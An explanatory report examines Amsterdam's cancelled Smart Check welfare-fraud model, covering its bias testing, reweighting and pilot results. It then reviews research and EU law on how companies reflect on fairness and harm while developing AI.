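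The city's existing process also harmed people. A caseworker checked every application for irregularities and sent the suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments could be late while this went on. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, and that in those cases the city might have "wrongly harassed people".

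Missing an error could hurt an applicant too, because people have to repay benefits they should not have received. The city's stated aim was to keep people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. They projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

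### Fifteen data points and a score

Smart Check used 15 data points about each applicant, including the number of addresses the city had on file. The public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, groups the data points under housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how it arrives at a score.

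The data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, from which it learned which features of an application were associated with investigators finding a problem. It gave each new application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

A flag was only a recommendation to investigate. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, decided on the benefit. The city also planned training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. These steps protected people from an automatic refusal, but a wrong flag could still put an applicant through a stressful investigation.

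### Checks before live use

By the time of the pilot, the city had taken most of the precautions that experts recommend.

- It completed assessments of the project's effects on data protection and human rights, and a separate AI impact assessment.
- It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. It also consulted university researchers and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally.
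- It presented the plan to a council that represented welfare recipients.
- It chose a definition of fairness, tested the model and its own caseworkers for bias, and retrained the model when it failed.
- It described the system in the public register.

Of these, the human rights assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials) was the most obvious place to ask whether the city should score applicants at all. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the assessments identified the remaining risks, but the entry doesn't list them. It links to the data protection assessment but not the IAMA, so readers of the entry can't see how the city weighed applicants' rights against the benefits of finding errors.

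The city also wrote a general guide for its developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). It includes several of the traps that Selbst and colleagues described, and its first step for developers is to ask what other solutions exist and why those were not good enough. These are the right questions, but the handbook is dated May 2022, the same month the city first tested a working Smart Check model, so it came too late to affect the decision to build, whatever the team had asked itself earlier.

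### The recipients' council

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and answered questions, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

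Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, sets out the council's reasons. The council thought treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the project disproportionate, because the city would process everybody's personal data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent.

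The city could reply that caseworkers already screened every application, so ending the project would not end the checks. If the model worked, fewer innocent people would face investigators. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the project was disproportionate, but it doesn't settle whether a city should predict which of its poorer residents are likely to have made a mistake.

In response, the developers cut the number of variables and removed age. According to Open Research Amsterdam, they also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They continued to build the model. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that "everyone was against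 it".

The city therefore acted on the council's objections to particular variables but overruled its objection to the model's purpose. In Schuurbiers's terms, the consultation produced first-order learning, which improves a project within its existing goal, when the council had asked for second-order learning, which questions the goal itself. It is fair to say that the city ignored the council's reflection, but only on the model's purpose. The council had done what Fish and Stark ask of affected people, including raising the option of not building the model, but it could only advise.

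Open Research Amsterdam describes the case more favourably, saying that citizens played a "crucial role" in development and that politicians eventually came to share their concerns. The concern about bias did reappear in the final decision, but that decision came 20 months after the letter, and by then the city had run the model on real applicants.

### Which wrong flags to count

To test the model for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. It chose the false positive share:

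$$\text{false positive share}_g=\frac{\text{people in group } g \text{ whom the model wrongly flags}}{\text{all people in group } g}$$

City officials compared the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. This share is calculated over everyone in the group, while the false positive rate is calculated only over people who did nothing wrong. Officials chose the share because an unfounded investigation is a burden, and they wanted groups to bear that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate, the proportion of flagged people who turn out to have done nothing wrong, because they thought it mostly measured the model's efficiency.

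Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares these measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
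| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the last row suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. For Dutch applicants, this is 34.6% × 39.6%, or 13.7%. If the city equalises the false positive share between groups but the model still flags one group more often, that group must have a lower false discovery rate. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially when the city corrected the model.

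Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it claims that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If groups differ in how often their applications really have a problem, a model that wrongly flags any applications can't equalise all four rows. But a more accurate model may narrow several gaps at once.

The City of Amsterdam handbook has a chart of questions to help developers choose a fairness measure, and it leads them to measures based on errors only if they trust their labels. The city admitted that labelling applications as worth investigating was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged one group more harshly, some wrong flags on that group would count as correct, and the measured bias would be smaller than the actual bias.

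### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

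The analysts measured the caseworkers' bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. This was one of the project's most useful findings because it gave the city a baseline for the model and revealed a fault in its existing process.

The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check unless they could correct the bias, so they retrained the model with different weights on the training examples. Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 past investigations of people with a Western nationality and 100 of people with a non-Western one. Investigators found a problem in 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. Half of the cases have a problem, so if problems were unrelated to nationality, there would be 50 cases in each of the four combinations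 of nationality group and outcome. The weight for each case is 50 divided by the actual number of cases in its combination.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

During training, an error on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much as an error on an unweighted case. Non-Western nationality is no longer correlated with problems in the weighted data, so the model gains less from using any data point that acts as a proxy for it. These numbers are invented, but the city shifted its weights in the same directions.

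Reweighting doesn't correct labels, so an unfair finding against someone stays in the data, though with less influence. It also balances only the groups the developers choose. Equal totals in the training data don't guarantee equal false positive shares among new applicants, so the city had to test the model again.

The new model passed, with almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women, because the city had corrected only for nationality. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

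De Zwart was not persuaded, and warned the city in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such bias would be hard to detect. The handbook had itself suggested looking at combinations of characteristics. But each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group, so a city soon has too few cases to test.

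De Zwart mainly questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The city went ahead and told its elected council about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in a pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The register puts the pilot in April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

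The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was hardly any better than they were at identifying problem applications. Its bias also seemed to have reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Caseworkers had also treated women and Dutch nationals worse.

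Open Research Amsterdam reports instead that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance is more convincing because Lighthouse published its method and analysed detailed results. However, it had to send its tests to the city, which ran them on the private data and returned only totals. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

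The pilot's results on bias may be better described as "inconclusive", at least for women. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men and 146 of the 800 women, or 22% more women than men. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The real numbers may have been different, and Lighthouse describes the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as substantial. Still, a pilot of this size could hardly have proved that the model was fair.

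The accounts also disagree about whether the model replaced human screening. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's biases with theirs. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison has to use the caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

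One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is that more than half of the past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A hypothetical model might flag 70% of applications with a problem and 20% of those without. Among 100 past investigations, half of them with a problem, it would flag 45 and be right about 35. Among 100 new applications, 7 of them with a problem, it would flag about 24 and be right about 5. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off above 0.56. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

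De Koning and others on the project wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended stopping, because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate, and could not be certain that it would meet this condition. The elected council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

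### What the team could have known earlier

The table shows who discovered each problem and when.

| Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Age was an unfair risk factor | The Participation Council, by March 2022 |
| Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals | City analysts, before the pilot |
| The first model more often wrongly flagged migrants and men | City analysts, in May 2022 |
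| Correcting for one characteristic could leave bias in combinations | De Zwart, before the pilot |
| The model increased the number of investigations | The city, from the pilot |
| The corrected model more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals | The city, from the pilot |
| The model more often wrongly flagged parents | Lighthouse Reports, after the pilot |

Amsterdam learned a lot before the pilot, some of it from people without technical roles. The pilot was still necessary, because nobody seems to have predicted that the bias would change direction, and discussion alone probably could not have revealed it.

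The extra investigations were easier to foresee because the city knew how its training data differed from ordinary applications. The handbook warns developers about this kind of mismatch.

The bias against parents is the clearest failure of reflection. Lighthouse found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate in the first model, and that reweighting by nationality widened the gap. A city spokesperson confirmed that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The city had reason to check, because its old Fraud Scorecard had used parenthood as a risk factor and the national scandal was about childcare benefits. It also had the data, since it later ran this test for Lighthouse.

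### Whether the process worked

The reporters write that the case could be seen as a success because the city tried a new approach with safeguards, found that it didn't work, and stopped before it could affect many more people. Consistent with this view, Groot Wassink told the council that he would have struggled to defend a pilot that revealed bias. De Koning admired the city's willingness to find out whether the model worked instead of assuming it did, although he would have kept going. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, argues that finding a fair system takes trial and error, and that people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold caseworkers.

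De Zwart sees the same precautions as evidence of failure because, in his view, the city used every tool that responsible AI offers and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Van der Vliet wasn't surprised by the result, which was one of the things her council had feared. IJmker praised the staff's care, but worried that their protocols had hidden political questions, such as when the city may profile people. She and some colleagues also asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact residents in person.

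The tests worked as a check on discrimination mainly because the city had promised to stop if it couldn't rule discrimination out, and an alderman kept the promise. There was no similar check on the project's purpose. De Zwart and the Participation Council both questioned it while there was time to change course, but the work could continue without anyone answering them. The politicians who could have settled the matter didn't hear about the project until it was nearly ready. A public debate in 2021 might have saved most of the money.

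It might also have left the caseworkers' bias undiscovered. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Van der Vliet had always considered that process discriminatory, and she saw this as a reason to fix the welfare system rather than automate part of it.

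De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to do the opposite of Smart Check: find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also use personal data and could be wrong, but mistakenly offering someone help does less harm than mistakenly investigating them.

### Recipients' views and later developments

Later research suggests that other benefit recipients share the distrust of those in Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) summarises surveys by Mengchen Dong and colleagues of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example eight weeks, for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to choose AI.

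People who did not receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who try to imagine recipients' views may make the same mistake, which is a good reason to consult recipients directly. Telling people they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical, though, and concerned AI that decides on benefits, whereas Smart Check only recommended investigations.

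Bodaar said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." The register now lists Smart Check as out of use. Elsewhere in the Netherlands, authorities still select people for fraud checks using risk indicators that are not transparent, according to a motion from the 2024–25 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The motion asked the government to tell people whenever an automated system had helped select them.

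Some recipients want much more than that. Kersing's doctoral thesis (2026) quotes Ceylan, a Dutch welfare recipient who thinks people should be able to see every file, note and notification that a municipality holds on them. Researchers also still have little evidence about how such systems behave. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system based on five years of real decisions, notes that few such evaluations exist of AI that public bodies have deployed.

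## What companies do with reflection

Few companies are as open with outsiders as Amsterdam was, so researchers learn about company practices mostly by asking employees. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the name many companies use for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar values.

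### Findings from 161 studies

Interviews were the main method in this research, appearing in 106 studies with 27 participants on average, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners report, but much weaker evidence of whether any method improves a system. The participants are also mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% and about 38%.

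In early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were usually responding to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative, and some had found bias "by happenstance". Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular procedures, dedicated staff and internal audits. Deng and colleagues also cite five studies from 2024 and 2025 in which teams looked for possible bias while still formulating the problem. They contrast this with Passi and Barocas's earlier finding that teams often neglected fairness at that stage.

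This is progress if the practitioners' accounts are accurate. But a team can look for bias early without debating the target. The CarCorp team could have checked its credit scores for racial disparities in the first week and never asked what would happen to people who scored below 500.

Practitioners also continue to describe the same obstacles. More than 120 of the studies report a lack of training, even among staff whose job is responsible AI. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other data can act as a proxy for it. In another, many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

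More than 120 studies also report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching products. The people who test for fairness often have to fit into the product team's schedule, and managers resist when the work costs money or delays a launch. Startups find it especially hard to spare the time. Over 100 studies found the available guidance and tools too general for daily work. Most tools examine a model's outputs, so they give little help with earlier decisions. Companies now consult users more often, but usually after settling the main features.

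### Two studies that found less

Two studies from December 2025 are less encouraging. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose projects covered 23 countries. Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed a project's goals against one another, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. One interviewee called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

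Only three of the 26 used measures designed for fairness. Eleven relied on general measures such as accuracy, and twelve did little or no evaluation of fairness. One participant thought a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. But a model can predict its target accurately and still disadvantage one group, as the hospital risk score did.

To study what practitioners read and write, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) also analysed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic articles in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*. Of the 202 passages about managing fairness, 55 dealt with training a model and correcting its bias, 31 with monitoring and evaluation, and only 14 with principles and policy requirements. The researchers conclude that the approach to managing fairness is mainly reactive.

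That conclusion is slightly overstated, because another 30 passages were about collecting and preparing data, which happens before training. Writers also choose what to publish, so their articles may not reflect what their companies do. It is easier to explain to outsiders how to correct bias in a trained model than why a team changed its target.

The interviews are harder to reconcile with the review, but differences in the samples probably explain much of the gap. Boufaied and colleagues didn't mention fairness when they recruited people, to avoid attracting those who already cared about it. Many of the newer studies in the review concern people with specialist jobs in responsible AI, who naturally describe more of that work. The 26 interviewees mostly worked in small or medium-sized teams and averaged about four and a half years' experience. Some worked on subjects such as wireless communication,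 where harm to a particular group may be less obvious.

The questions also affected the answers. Boufaied and colleagues asked what people do when fairness competes with performance and deadlines, so someone who tests for bias on most projects could still admit to skipping those tests under pressure. However, eleven interviewees had no technique for promoting fairness, so the wording of one question can't fully explain the results.

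Both sets of findings could be true if some companies, mostly large ones, now employ specialists while many ordinary teams do little. Some of the improvement over time may also come from researchers interviewing more specialists than they used to. One study in the review avoids this problem because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence of a change in attitudes than a comparison of different groups, although it doesn't show that their products changed.

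### A checklist that practitioners helped to write

Many companies use checklists to try to make reflection routine. The best-known study of how to design one is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), by Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach. Stark later developed the four reflexive values with Fish.

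Madaio and colleagues revised the checklist over several rounds with help from 48 practitioners. At the time, fairness work often depended on one or two people who cared about it and had no official process to use. Practitioners wanted a checklist that would fit into their existing work and give those people some backing. A data scientist who doubts that sales figures measure merit can more easily say so if examining the target is the next item on the agenda.

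The checklist covers a product from the first idea to its maintenance after launch. At the start, the team is meant to consider whether the system should exist and whether it needs AI. If the team finds a possible harm it can't reduce, it should record why or consider stopping. Fish and Stark later asked modellers to settle these questions before writing code.

A checklist can also replace the discussion it is supposed to start. If the hiring team's form has only a "done" box beside an item about whom the system might harm, someone can tick it in a few seconds. Completing the item takes longer than a short conversation if the team must also write down which applicants it considered, who disagreed and what it changed. Practitioners in the 2020 study feared that people would tick boxes without discussing the items, and Deng and colleagues found the same fear in later studies, usually where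 teams lacked time. They also cite a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their own work, which takes effort and at least requires people to think about what each item means.

### Staff who think it does not concern them

Checklists support people who already want to raise a concern. Most staff don't have that motivation, and researchers know less about them because they rarely volunteer for studies of ethics. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues first observed and interviewed people at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI. A governance team had prepared templates and training, and it coached data scientists individually.

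The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One skipped the fairness section of a template and filled in only the part that helped with her immediate task. One team completed its forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist said the project had none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that staff had learned from news coverage to think of fairness as a matter of race and gender, so they saw no problem in a project that involved neither.

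The researchers therefore built a program that uses a language model to write short stories about harm that a practitioner's own system could cause. They call these "sticky stories" and want them to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one example, a model schedules lift repairs according to how often people use each lift. David is the only employee who uses the accessible lift, so the model keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

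To find less obvious harms, the program combines different kinds of harm with different people, including some that developers tend to forget. It then rewrites the results to make them less predictable and selects the two most severe. The stories are deliberate triggers for reflection of the kind Sengers and colleagues wanted.

In an experiment, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects. The researchers advertised it as a study of model evaluation and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, some read sticky stories and others read ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a single prompt.

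| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read ordinary ones, and found more kinds of harm. Some also questioned their own methods, and one realised that people should be checking the model's output, which the team had never done. Everyone first did the task without stories, so practice could explain some of the change between tasks, but not the difference between the two groups.

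The sticky stories are less accurate than ordinary ones. The program looks for severe and surprising harms, which may be unlikely, and an automated check rated 89% of sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98% of ordinary stories. A team that remembers the man in the lift might spend its time on a rare accident and overlook a small disadvantage that affects thousands of people. The experiment measured attention and the number of harms people found, but not whether anyone built a better product.

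### Reading a code of ethics

An older experiment did try to measure decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They also gave some participants the code and told them to consider it. Those participants' decisions did not differ measurably from the others'.

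The code may still have an effect too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The scenarios were also hypothetical. Participants had no deadline and no manager to disappoint, so they may have chosen well without help.

Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that general reminders to be ethical work. Prompts that have produced a response tend to be about a particular system. The sticky stories described the practitioner's own project, and the datasheet in Karen Boyd's experiment described the photographs that engineers were about to use. A hiring team would probably get more from the question "What happens to applicants who took parental leave?" than from a general principle against discrimination.

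But the studies of sticky stories and datasheets mainly counted the problems people raised, while McNamara and colleagues looked at what people would do. The results are compatible, because a team can list more harms and then make the same product. A useful study would give both kinds of prompt to people facing a real choice, such as whether to delay a launch, and test whether the more specific prompt changes their decision.

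### Reflecting within a framework and on it

Even people who reflect carefully may not question the assumptions of their own profession. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) distinguish reflection within a professional framework from reflection on the framework itself. They interviewed 14 people who worked on AI to combat human trafficking, in companies, law enforcement, research and survivor support. All of them were trying to reduce exploitation, so a lack of good intentions can't explain their disagreements.

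One participant used data from the dark web, a hidden part of the internet, to investigate trafficking. This person checked the data for bias and recorded where they came from. The checks could make the results more reliable, but they stayed within an investigator's framework and did not address whether investigators should collect and combine so much personal data at all.

Another participant, who built tools for police and border staff, questioned how such systems define vulnerability. If a system gives priority only to women and children, it can never treat a man as highly vulnerable, however carefully the developers check its data. This participant was reflecting on the framework. The distinction is close to Schuurbiers's first-order and second-order learning, but it puts more emphasis on what a profession teaches people to notice.

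Questioning the framework didn't guarantee a result. The alternative way of assessing vulnerability was little used. A third participant, who had spent a career in commercial technology, admitted having "a lot of blind spots" but said the business still needed to make money first.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were better able to act when they had time and resources, experience of more than one profession, and a role that gave them authority. One team was designing a tool to screen workers for possible exploitation. Frontline staff supported adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names, but the developers judged the risk to workers too great and left the photographs out. One developer credited the "luxury of time" at their research institute for the team's fieldwork and repeated revisions. Someone on a fellowship also wanted to spend time with the people a tool would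 affect, but had no budget or contacts for it and lost motivation.

The link with experience in several professions is plausible but uncertain. People who tend to question things may be more likely to change professions, so changing professions might not be the cause. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and interviewed no survivors. They recommend that teams record the options they rejected as well as what they built, which would let a later reviewer see a choice such as leaving out photographs.

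### When raising a concern changes nothing

Some employees notice a serious problem, say so, and still can't change the outcome. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes the case of "Francine", who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at borders. The client wanted help improving its installation of the company's software, and Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting.

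Francine's immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs. The executive argued that if they could refuse this client, anybody could stop work because of personal values. The company then hired an outside contractor, so Francine didn't have to do the work herself, but the client still got what it wanted.

Wong argues that researchers have concentrated on tools that help individual workers notice ethical problems, and have assumed those workers have the power to act. Francine, for example, needed no help noticing the problem. Wong wants researchers to work on infrastructure as well, meaning the company procedures, communities of employees, standards and laws that determine what happens after someone speaks up. Shilton's values levers help start a discussion, but someone still has to decide what to do as a result.

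One of his proposals is to redesign existing company procedures, such as privacy reviews and risk assessments. For the hiring model, the company could require a written answer to every objection before launch and let someone outside the product team judge whether each answer is good enough. The executive at Francine's company had a point, because a firm can't easily operate if every employee has a veto. But the company could set rules for which clients it will refuse and let employees bring cases under those rules. Francine could still lose, but managers would have to give a reason that others could examine.

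The idea is more of an agenda than a tested method, and the case rests on one person's account. The evidence from companies is mixed. Deng and colleagues describe a proposal for review boards modelled on the ethics committees that approve research on people. Few companies have such boards, and existing ones often lack clear authority or money. A board that can only advise would be in the same position as Amsterdam's Participation Council.

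### What European law requires during development

Laws can give employees an argument that managers take seriously. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use regulation to win support for responsible AI, and that companies start preparing before a law applies. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates more of the development process than New York's rules on hiring tools do. Its main development duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

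The provider of a hiring model has to do several things before putting it on the market or into use:

- **Risks.** It must look for foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights throughout the lifecycle, and test the model against measures chosen in advance.
- **Data.** It must examine the data for bias and set out its assumptions about what they measure.
- **Documentation.** It must explain the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is meant to optimise.
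- **Oversight.** It must design the system so that people can supervise it and override its results.

The European law's duties on data and documentation come closest to reflexive design. A company that used sales figures as its hiring system's target would have to record why it thought they identified good employees. New York's law requires no such explanation. But the European law doesn't generally require a provider to consult job applicants, and apart from a short list of banned uses, it lets the company decide whether to build a system.

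The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their training and testing and give information to companies that build on them. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a company that starts building a hiring model in December 2026 has about a year to prepare.

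A company could also meet the duties on paper without changing much. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and compare it with what happened after the United States outlawed workplace discrimination. Employers set up personnel procedures, and courts could treat these as evidence of proper care even when the employers' practices stayed the same. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

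A provider can train a model on sales figures, find that it works well enough, and only then write down its reasons for choosing that target. To check for this, an inspector could compare the date of the explanation with the date of the first trained model, and ask which other targets the team had considered.
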